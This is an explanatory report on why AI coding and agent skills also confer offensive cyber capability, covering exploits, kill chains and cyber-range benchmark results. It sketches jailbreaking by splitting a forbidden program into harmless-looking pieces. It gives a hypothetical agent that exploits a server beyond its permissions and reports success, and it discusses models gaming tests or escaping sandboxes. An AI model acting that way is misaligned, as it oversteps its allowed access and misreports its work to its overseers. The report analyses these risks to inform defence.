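# The dual-use problem in AI: why valuable coding and agent capabilities also create cyber risk

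## What does dual use mean, and which AI capabilities does it concern?

A capability is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Skill with computer code is a leading example in artificial intelligence. A company can give an AI model the code of its own payment program and ask where the flaws are so that its engineers can fix them, and a thief can ask the same model the same question about someone else's payment program. The two requests may match word for word, and an answer that helps the company would help the thief just as much.

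Customers pay AI developers for models that write, repair and run software. A model needs much the same skills to find and attack weaknesses in other people's software. This dual-use problem became prominent in April 2026 with *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme through which the AI company Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations for defensive work and withheld it from everyone else.

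### From export control to software

The term developed in export control, the licensing system governments use to limit what companies sell abroad. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The US National Academies describe it as an informal body without a treaty, whose members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Electronics and computers were hard to control this way because both factories and armies could use them. In the 1970s, the US adopted export controls to limit the Soviet Union's access to high-performance computing (*Mind the Gap*, 2024).

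The origin of the term "dual use" is uncertain. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) attributes it to the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body of the US Congress, in the 1990s. That is probably too late, because Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, a 1991 history covering 1949 to 1989, already treats "dual use technologies" as a familiar category alongside munitions.

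US regulators long used "dual use" as a convenient label. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dual use exports* (2010) uses it to distinguish goods under one agency's rules from those under another's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses US exports, later gave a fuller definition in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013). Under that definition, a dual-use item has civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union passed its first dual-use laws in 1994, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2021). The current EU definition, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, expressly includes software, and the list of controlled items ranges from nuclear materials to information security.

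Software fitted this system badly. Encryption protects a bank transfer and a spy's message with the same mathematics, yet in the early 1990s US rules classed encryption products as munitions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, describes an awkward split between what Americans could use at home and what they could share abroad, which lasted until the Clinton administration loosened many of the controls later in the decade. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI with cryptography because both consist of algorithms, run on ordinary hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. The report also cited export controls on cryptography and network security tools as cautionary tales. The 2013 rules on "intrusion software" under the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, are part of that history.

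The distinction between civil and military use also fails to separate harmful from harmless uses of hacking skills. A gang that extorts money from a hospital is civilian, while a defence ministry that repairs its own servers is military. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of language technology, likewise found that the EU's definition fits only some of the projects in that field. A definition from research ethics fits hacking better. It describes dual-use research as work that promises a benefit but that others could directly misapply. US biosecurity advisers adopted this definition in 2007, and *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that nothing in it limits it to the life sciences.

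Almost any tool can hurt someone, so a broad definition of dual use can include too much. *Thorny Roses* cites the ethicist David Resnik's warning that too wide a definition makes the risks unmanageable. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) still found no standard definition of the term for AI. In computer security, at least, the useful distinction is between legitimate and harmful purposes, whoever pursues them.

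### Separate versions, shared products and general skills

A seller or a government has more control over a dual-use product when its two uses are easier to separate. Some products come in a different version for each use. Microsoft offered its HoloLens 2 headset commercially and contracted to build the US Army a different version that shows the positions of friendly units. A government can restrict the army headset and leave the commercial one on sale.

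Other products have a single version with two uses. A satellite navigation receiver can guide a hiker or a missile. The seller cannot remove the part that guides missiles, but can find out who is buying. According to EUR-Lex, EU exporters who apply for a licence must tell the authorities the end user, the destination country and the intended use.

A general skill is harder to control than a product. *Definitions of Dual-use Related Concepts by the U.S. Department of Defense*, from AFCEA (an association for military communications and electronics), separates methods such as soldering and computer-aided design from products such as satellite navigation. Someone who can solder can work on a radio or a weapon, and a course can't teach the skill for radios alone.

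Coding ability in AI models is dual-use. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack software. According to the paper, this ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. The prompt for finding flaws amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program", which someone could use whether or not they owned the program.

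A developer can still offer two versions of a model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both from June 2026, were closely related, but Stokel-Walker reports that Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted. This resembles the army and commercial headsets, except that both models have the skill and differ in the restraints around it, so the skill remains if the restraints fail. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue more generally in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that most AI technology does not inherently favour attack or defence, and that which one it favours depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. They allow for exceptions, and note that one system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

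### Flaws, exploits and patches

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Computers on a network acknowledge received data by range, such as bytes 1 to 10. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. As Carlini and colleagues explain, an attacker could send a start value about two billion places from the real data. The system's arithmetic would then overflow, making two mutually exclusive conditions both true and crashing the machine.

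The flaw had been a *zero-day* for 27 years, a vulnerability with no fix because the software's maker does not yet know about it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since issued a *patch*, a software change that removes the vulnerability.

An *exploit* is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Many vulnerabilities never lead to one. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that decodes video, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working exploit. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were more worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an exploit, and to join those blocks into a complete attack, than by its ability to find flaws.

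A working exploit for a software flaw can appear years after the flaw is discovered, as happened with PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Two flaws that researchers later named PHP2Shell had been in PHP for more than a decade when a 2024 security audit found one of them. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the maintainers knew of no way to use it to run code, disagreed over how to fix it, and let the work stall. In 2026, a research team called Calif built working exploits with the help of AI, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). An attacker could now run code on a remote web server without logging in, according to *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026).

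The first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October 2026, four days before the patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, notes that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and a patch protects only the machines on which someone has installed it. The flaw from the 2024 audit was no longer strictly a zero-day by then, because the maintainers had known of it for two years, but users were just as exposed as if it had been.

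### Agents and safeguards

An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or browser. Carlini and colleagues used an agent to search for software flaws. The model read a program's code, guessed where a vulnerability might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated these steps until it either wrote a report with a demonstration exploit or concluded that there was no bug. A chatbot without tools could have made the guess, but a person would have had to test it.

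A *safeguard* is any measure that limits harmful use of a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes two examples. The company trains its models to refuse requests that would enable clear abuse, and it uses monitoring that can block an answer or pass the request to a less capable model. Such monitoring often relies on a *classifier*, a separate automated system that flags or blocks requests and answers it rates as harmful. A classifier that blocks requests for password-stealing software might also block a teacher's request for help with a lesson on password theft. Wrongly flagging or blocking a harmless request in this way is called a *false positive*.

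A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user might split a forbidden program into harmless-looking pieces and ask for them one at a time. Users of an *open-weight model* have less need for such tricks, because anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it on their own machines without the developer's classifier. Corsi and colleagues give the example of BLOOM, an early language model whose weights and code were both public. Users can also retrain an open-weight model, either to detect attacks or to give answers that its developer wanted it to refuse.

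### The stages of an intrusion

Exploiting a vulnerability is one step in an intrusion, and security specialists call the full series of steps a kill chain. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends that companies map these steps with established schemes such as the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. The schemes differ in detail, but four broad stages are enough to show how closely an intruder's work resembles ordinary jobs.

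In *reconnaissance*, the intruder learns which of a company's computers can be reached from the internet, what software they run, and who works at the company. The company's own security staff keep the same kind of inventory so they know which machines lack a patch.

*Entry* may come through an exploit, a stolen password or a deceptive email. The defensive counterpart is penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its systems and report how they did it, so defenders use exploits too. Stokel-Walker reports that when the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on its own code, the model could combine minor bugs and write demonstration attacks to check whether the bugs were exploitable.

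The intruder then *spreads* through the network by looking for passwords on the first machine, gaining higher privileges and logging in to other machines. According to Anthropic, one set of flaws that Mythos Preview found in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, would have let an attacker go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. System administrators are authorized to have that kind of control, and an intruder with an administrator's password may type the same commands that administrators routinely run when they log in to many machines.

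The last stage is *theft or damage*. Copying a database out of the network resembles making a backup or moving to a new data centre, and encrypting or wiping disks resembles routine maintenance of company laptops. The resemblance is weaker than in the earlier stages, because no ordinary job involves writing a ransom note or destroying the owner's only backups.

At most steps in the chain, the owner's permission separates legitimate work from crime. That permission depends on people and contracts, so it seldom appears in the code or commands. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly calls the use of language models in cybersecurity "inherently dual use".

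Its member companies do not treat every such use as an extreme risk. Their thresholds mostly concern two abilities: enabling people with little security training to carry out sophisticated attacks, and running an attack from start to finish without human help. Testers measure the second ability on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network. In controlled tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it network access.

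### Misuse and agents that exceed their instructions

In those tests the model attacked because people had directed it to. Harm outside the laboratory can likewise start with a person who uses a model to break into a system, but it can also start with an agent that does something its user never asked for. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers' safety frameworks separate deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards that arise from a model's cyber skills. A 2023 US executive order grouped similar concerns under the term "dual-use foundation models". Its description, which *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* quotes, covered models that help non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction and models that evade human control through deception.

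The two sources of harm involve the same skills but need different protections. For example, an engineer might tell an agent to get a broken program running when the program needs a file on a server the agent has no permission to enter. A capable agent could find a vulnerability in the server, take the file and report success. Checking the engineer's identity would not prevent this, because the engineer is an honest employee, and neither would a classifier that read only the request, because the request is harmless. Preventing it requires monitoring what the agent does and limiting what it can reach. Carlini and colleagues ran their searches for vulnerabilities inside a container with no connection to the internet or other systems, so an agent that strayed from its task would have had little else to attack.

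## Why does skill at building software bring skill at attacking it?

Repairing a program and breaking into it both start with working out what the code does when its input is wrong. Tracing one flaw from the first reading of the code shows which steps the two jobs share and which only an attacker has to take.

### One flaw, repaired and attacked

Suppose a company runs a server that accepts short messages from anyone on the internet. Each message begins with a number that gives the length of the text after it. The programmer set aside 256 bytes of memory for the text, and the server copies in as many bytes as the number specifies. The code doesn't check whether the text will fit.

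An engineer who has to make the server safe reads the code that handles messages and notices that the sender supplies the message length. She suspects that a long message would overflow the 256 bytes of memory set aside for it, so she writes a small program that sends 5,000 bytes and states that length correctly. The server copies all of them into the 256-byte space, overwrites the data stored next to it, and crashes. She then adds a check that rejects any message longer than 256 bytes and runs the test again. The server rejects the message and keeps running. She also runs the older tests to make sure that ordinary messages still get through.

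An attacker reads the same code if it is public, or works backwards from the finished program if it isn't. He makes the same guess, sends the same message to his own copy of the server, and watches it crash. So far the two have done the same work, and their test programs could be identical. An attacker who only wants to knock the server offline can stop here.

An attacker who wants to run his own commands on the company's machine still has most of the work to do, because a crashed program can't run them. He has to overrun the 256-byte space in a way that keeps the program running under his control. To do that, he must learn what the program stores next to that space, find something there that determines what the program does next, and replace it without damaging everything around it. Many modern systems make this harder by placing data at different memory addresses each time a program starts,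 so the attacker can't know in advance where anything is. Some also confine a program in a *sandbox*, a barrier that stops an attacker who controls one part from controlling the rest. He may need a second flaw to learn the addresses and a third to get out of the sandbox.

A test that triggers a bug therefore shows that someone can reach the bug, but leaves open whether an attacker could do harm with it, according to Cheng and colleagues. An attack also has to be reliable. An engineer's test can fail nine times in ten and still reveal the flaw, whereas an attacker may get one attempt before the target crashes and its owner starts looking for the cause. The publicly known exploits for one flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge, worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test that produced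 this result, had once discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had quickly dismissed it as too complex.

Some flaws leave the attacker much less to do. If the server in the example sent each text back to its sender, a false length would make it also send whatever came next in memory. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, worked this way. A stranger could ask a server for up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might contain passwords or the server's secret keys. The attacker didn't need control of the machine, and the test a developer would use to check for the flaw was nearly the same as the attack.

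Defenders sometimes need to turn a crash into a working exploit too. Maintainers with more bug reports than time fix the dangerous bugs first, and a working exploit is the clearest proof of danger. PHP's maintainers had no such proof when they let one PHP2Shell repair stall. Repairs can also help attackers. The engineer's patch adds a check at the line where one was missing, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can find the flaw. In ExploitBench, the V8 test that Lee helped create, a model gets the flawed version and the patch and has to write an exploit.

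### Long tasks

Much of what customers now buy is a model's ability to keep working on a long task. In its announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic relays a report from the payments company Stripe that the model completed a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day. A migration replaces an old way of doing something with a new one wherever it occurs. Stripe said this one would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

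An agent making a change throughout a large codebase has to find each place that needs editing, make the edit, run the tests, read the errors, and keep track of what remains over many steps. An intruder in an unfamiliar network also searches, tries something, reads the error, and tries something else. An agent that gives up after a few failures is poor at both jobs. ExploitBench allowed each model up to 300 turns per flaw, and one version of the test added prompts that encouraged a model to continue if it stopped too soon.

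Note-taking is also useful for both building and attacking software, since an agent that can record which files it has migrated can also record which machines it has searched. Anthropic let two models keep notes in files while they played the card game *Slay the Spire*, and found that the notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as that of an older model, Opus 4.8.

Recovering from errors matters a great deal in long tasks, because small chances of failure compound. If an agent succeeds at each step 70% of the time, its chance of finishing a task with ten steps, all of which must succeed, is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. If it notices each failure and tries that step once more, its chance of success at each step rises to 91%, and its chance of finishing rises to about 39%. This calculation assumes that the second try is independent of the first and that a failed step does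 no lasting damage. Those assumptions are fairly realistic for a migration, where the agent can undo a bad change, but less so for an intrusion, where a failed step may crash the target or alert its owner.

Agents can also work in parallel. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that users of Codex, the company's coding agent, increasingly run several tasks at once. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic hopes eventually to run millions of copies of Claude simultaneously, some on assignments that last for weeks. Agents working in such numbers could keep all of a company's ten thousand servers up to date, but they could also help a criminal attack many companies at once.

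Until recently, cyberattacks required skilled people. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of trained attackers has limited the number of attacks far more than a shortage of weak targets has. They attribute this partly to well-paid software jobs, which reward many of the same skills and drew in people who could have become criminals. The overlap between building and attacking software therefore shaped the labour market before AI models had either skill.

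The skills of building and attacking software overlap least in stealth, because penetration testing is the only ordinary job that resembles evading a company's defences. A maintenance agent has no reason to hide, and it has valid passwords, documentation and an owner who can answer questions. An intruder has to guess at the layout of the network while avoiding the people who watch it.

### How training rewards both

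Developers teach models many of these skills through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system grades each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever led to high scores more likely. The grading has to be quick and consistent because the model makes so many attempts. Grading code can be as simple as running it against a set of tests, while grading an essay takes a reader with taste and time.

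The flawed server would make a good training exercise. The developer gives the model the code and the message that crashes it, and rewards the model if the server no longer crashes on that message and still handles ordinary ones. This can be checked without anyone reading the repair. To turn this into an exercise in attack, the developer withholds the message, asks the model to write one, and rewards any message that crashes the flawed server but not the repaired one.

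ExploitBench grades its easier levels in much this way, by running a model's work on the flawed and patched versions of V8 and comparing the results. For the harder levels, functions built into V8 set a challenge that an exploit can meet only if it has gained the power that the level tests for. The test repeats the challenge with memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails. Cheng and colleagues describe two other tests that a computer can also score. In ExploitGym, the model has to retrieve newly generated text that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. SCONE-bench scores a model by how much simulated money it steals from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The researchers used all three tests to measure finished models, but a developer could use the same kind of score as a reward during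 training.

Murphy and Stone argue that cyber skills are easier to train than some other dangerous ones because an attack on a computer takes place entirely on computers. A model can practise on virtual machines at any scale, whereas making a biological weapon requires a laboratory. Their argument isn't evidence that any particular developer has trained a model to attack.

Ordinary coding exercises may also teach models to think somewhat like attackers, because a score based on results rewards any route to the result. In ExploitGym, models often captured the target text through a different flaw from the one they had been given, and the benchmark needed a separate AI judge to tell the two cases apart. ExploitBench scans transcripts for cheating. Coding exercises have similar loopholes. For example, a model that can edit the tests can pass them without fixing the code. Developers try to close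 such loopholes, but wherever they miss one, training rewards the model for doing what hackers do, which is finding out what a system allows instead of doing what its builder intended.

### What coding is worth

Developers have strong commercial reasons to keep improving these skills. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the public in May 2025. By February 2026, the company put Claude Code's run-rate revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $2.5 billion. That was about 18% of Anthropic's total run-rate revenue, which was $14 billion according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026).

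Later figures are less certain. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) puts Claude Code's revenue above $6 billion at the end of March, above $10 billion a month later and above $14 billion in June. It puts Anthropic's total at about $65 billion at the end of July, which would make Claude Code's share roughly a fifth. That share understates how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding, because customers also use its models through other companies' programming tools.

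An estimate for the whole market is higher. In a blog post, the software vendor MindStudio says coding makes up 51% of all business use of generative AI, citing the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and "use" could mean spending, requests or time, so the number is best taken as a rough sign that coding is the largest single use.

Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in early June 2026, according to OpenAI, and 20 million by late August, according to Huxiu. In June, developers were the largest group, and about a fifth of users were other office workers who used it for reports, spreadsheets and research. As more people use a coding agent for work other than coding, it becomes harder to tell which revenue depends on skill with code.

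Anthropic also earns more when its agents work for longer, so it makes money from the same persistence that would help an intruder. Franzen reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, with 80% of it from usage-based charges. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and $50 per million it writes. An agent that spends a day on a migration uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers a question.

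Anthropic told investors about the cyber risk of its models in *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public prospectus it filed in October to sell shares on the stock market. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the prospectus names "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" as ways people could misuse the company's models, and adds that attackers have already used AI to discover vulnerabilities, write malware and avoid detection. It also warns that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them before. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is poor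 evidence of how likely each risk is. It does show that Anthropic regards misuse as a risk to its business as well as to the public.

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the nine-month total was about $33 billion, of which roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion came from those customers. This figure could easily mislead, because little of that revenue may have had anything to do with hacking. Some outside experts think much of it came from *distillation*, in which a customer sends a model enormous numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a competing model.

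CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company filed confidentially for its own share sale in June 2026. OpenAI's investors have had less to read because a confidential filing keeps the draft prospectus out of public view while regulators review it.

### Did the ability come from general gains?

If skill at attacking software comes with skill at writing it, a developer can't sell a model that codes well without also creating one that can attack. Anthropic gives roughly this account of Mythos Preview, attributing the model's skill at attack to general improvements rather than explicit training.

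Some evidence is consistent with the idea that skill at attacking software comes with broader improvements in a model's abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes it as substantially better than earlier models at security, and also at software engineering, reasoning, using computers and assisting with research. Training only in hacking would not be expected to improve all of these together. Anthropic found a similar pattern in biology when it asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Its Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated models dedicated to work on proteins, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task.

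However, the claim's wording leaves a lot open, because a model can learn about attacks without any exercises designed to teach them. The public web contains security textbooks, detailed accounts of old intrusions and working exploits, and bug-fixing exercises taken from real projects will include security flaws. Anthropic says its training material included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and that "substantial" further training followed. It doesn't name the exercises, so outsiders can't tell how much practice the model had with vulnerabilities. Anthropic also has some interest in the claim, because if the ability comes with general progress, the company bears less blame for creating it and its warning that rivals will soon have it too is more persuasive.

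Writing exploits lagged behind finding bugs, which is harder to explain. In the V8 test, according to Cheng and colleagues, every model could trigger the flaws, but none before Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress on the building blocks of an exploit. Anthropic had been selling Claude Code to programmers since May 2025, well before that model appeared. So for a time, models coded well enough for people to pay for them but could not get further than triggering the flaws. Writing exploits looks like a separate skill, which someone would have to teach.

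It could also be the same skill applied to a longer chain of steps. If general progress raises an agent's success at each step of the ten-step task from 70% to 95%, its chance of completing a one-step task, such as triggering a bug, rises by the same amount, but its chance of completing all ten steps rises from 3% to 60%. A test that counted only finished exploits would show almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even though the agent had only become more reliable. SCONE-bench, which measures the money stolen, gives this explanation some support, since the amount that Anthropic's models could steal grew exponentially over about a year of releases. But attacking a smart contract doesn't involve the memory tricks needed to exploit V8, so the benchmark is limited evidence about V8 exploits.

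Human experience suggests that writing exploits requires some knowledge beyond general programming skill. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart, which found that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average, and that vulnerability researchers fell out of date after about three years. General programming skill lasts longer than that, so what goes out of date is presumably knowledge of particular systems and their current defences. A model may be able to make up for missing knowledge by reading the source code, which it does much faster than a person.

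Tools also account for part of the ability. Besides Mythos Preview, only one model on ExploitBench's scoreboard took full control of the V8 process. It did so on just two flaws, with the help of a proprietary *scaffold*, software that manages a model's prompts and tools. Specialised models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber are weaker evidence that attacking software is a separate skill from building it, because a security version may differ from the ordinary model mainly in what it refuses to do.

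Comparing coding scores with exploit scores across many models would give some evidence on whether coding skill brings exploit skill, but Cheng and colleagues report only the exploit scores. Even a close match would not prove that one skill leads to the other, because developers tend to improve everything at once. A company that quietly added security exercises to each new model's training would also produce the same pattern.

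Anthropic's explanation is convincing for finding and triggering bugs and for sustaining work on long tasks, because ordinary software work directly requires these skills. It is plausible for turning a crash into control, but there it depends on the company's own account of its training. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model identically, except for leaving security exercises and writing about exploits out of one copy's training, and then giving both the same flaws to exploit. If the copy trained without that material did nearly as well, this would show that the ability comes with coding skill. If it could cause a crash but go no further, developers could choose whether to teach the remaining steps.

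## How well can current models attack computer systems?

By December 2026, the strongest models could take over a well-secured simulated company network without human help, although the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Models had already outgrown a series of easier tests. Every test gives the model something a real attacker would have to get without help, such as the location of a flaw or a first foothold in the network, so a score means little without the details of the set-up.

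### Puzzles and known flaws

The simplest tests are *capture-the-flag* challenges, which come from competitions for human hackers. The organisers hide a piece of text, called the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and a player proves success by submitting it. The Cybench benchmark contains 40 of these challenges from four competitions. They leave out much of what makes a real intrusion hard, because the player knows there is a way in, the system is small, and nobody is looking for intruders.

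CyberGym tests models on 1,507 flaws in real software, all of which developers have since fixed. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to write an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the patched version. The model doesn't have to find the flaw itself or exploit it beyond causing the crash.

By spring 2026, neither test could distinguish between the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, found that Mythos Preview had essentially reached the ceiling on both. That ceiling can be below 100% because some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make clear that only the described flaw counts, so a model can lose the point by crashing the program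 in some other way. Anthropic found that frontier models succeeded more than 95% of the time if any crash counted.

Models were already close to the maximum score on these tests, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview. This misled some sceptics into concluding that Anthropic had exaggerated. Some comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April.

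### Writing exploits

ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both new in spring 2026, require a working exploit. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in the V8 browser engine and separately scores 16 abilities along the path from crash to control. The highest is *arbitrary code execution*, where the attacker can run any code with the powers of the whole V8 process. In a browser, this is like taking over a tab. V8's own sandbox stays on during the test.

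Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, according to Cheng and colleagues. It was also the only model that could reliably escape the sandbox, which it did on more than half of the flaws.

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, with 898 tasks drawn from the V8 JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel, and a wide range of open-source programs. Given two hours per task, Mythos Preview solved 157 by exploiting the intended flaw, while Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year, solved 15. Including tasks solved through other flaws raises the totals to 226 and 36. These higher totals are a better guide to danger because a real attacker can use any flaw that works.

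Mythos Preview's success rates on the two tests, 51% and 17%, aren't comparable. ExploitGym's standard runs turn off common defences, which makes the tasks easier. But ExploitGym also includes flaws that probably can't lead to code execution. Its designers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws probably can. If the share is 65%, about 584 tasks are solvable, and Mythos Preview solved 27% of those.

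Both tests give the model the flaw's location. SCONE-bench, the test with simulated money, also requires the model to find the flaw. Anthropic updated it with 12 smart contracts that thieves had attacked in 2026, too late for the thefts to appear in any tested model's training data. Mythos Preview broke into all 12 and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model. This result is weak evidence about finding flaws in large programs, because the model had eight attempts at each contract and a smart contract is usually far shorter than a browser.

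### Simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can join many steps into one intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

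In these ranges, the model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The AI Security Institute also notes that the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model could try thousands of passwords in a minute without penalty, whereas a company's security team might lock it out.

The number of attempts also affects the results. OpenAI counts one of its own ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts would pass that test 99.7% of the time if the attempts are independent, because the chance of failing all 16 is only about 0.3%. This measure is suitable for assessing the threat from a criminal who can attack many similar companies and needs only one success, but it overstates the threat to a single company that would notice the first failure.

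Models also do better when they can use more tokens. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, rather than every 8 months as it had previously estimated, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. But AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task for that estimate, compared with up to 100 million on The Last Ones.

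### Is the jump in exploiting flaws or in finding them?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. These results show a clear jump in exploitation ability, but the intervals are too wide to establish its size.

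The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In June 2026, there was no good benchmark for this skill on which the best models could still improve, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, spending also surged when Mythos Preview arrived, because Project Glasswing offered partners up to $100 million in credits for searching their code. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

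Two cases support that explanation. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more than those scanners had. Mozilla, however, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw.

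Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Both strengths follow from its skill with exploits, which lets it check suspected flaws. They would also help an attacker pick the few flaws worth using from a long list of possible ones.

### Later models

Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June 2026, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack tasks from the security company Irregular, it finished 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

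Claude Mythos 5.2 appears to be better at finding flaws than Mythos 5.1. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches of Firefox, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). He was comparing separate search campaigns, so some of the difference may come from how Mozilla ran them. Anthropic also tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. The models may have read about some of these flaws in training. Even so, the modest gap fits Epoch AI's view that skill at finding flaws isn't confined to the most restricted models.

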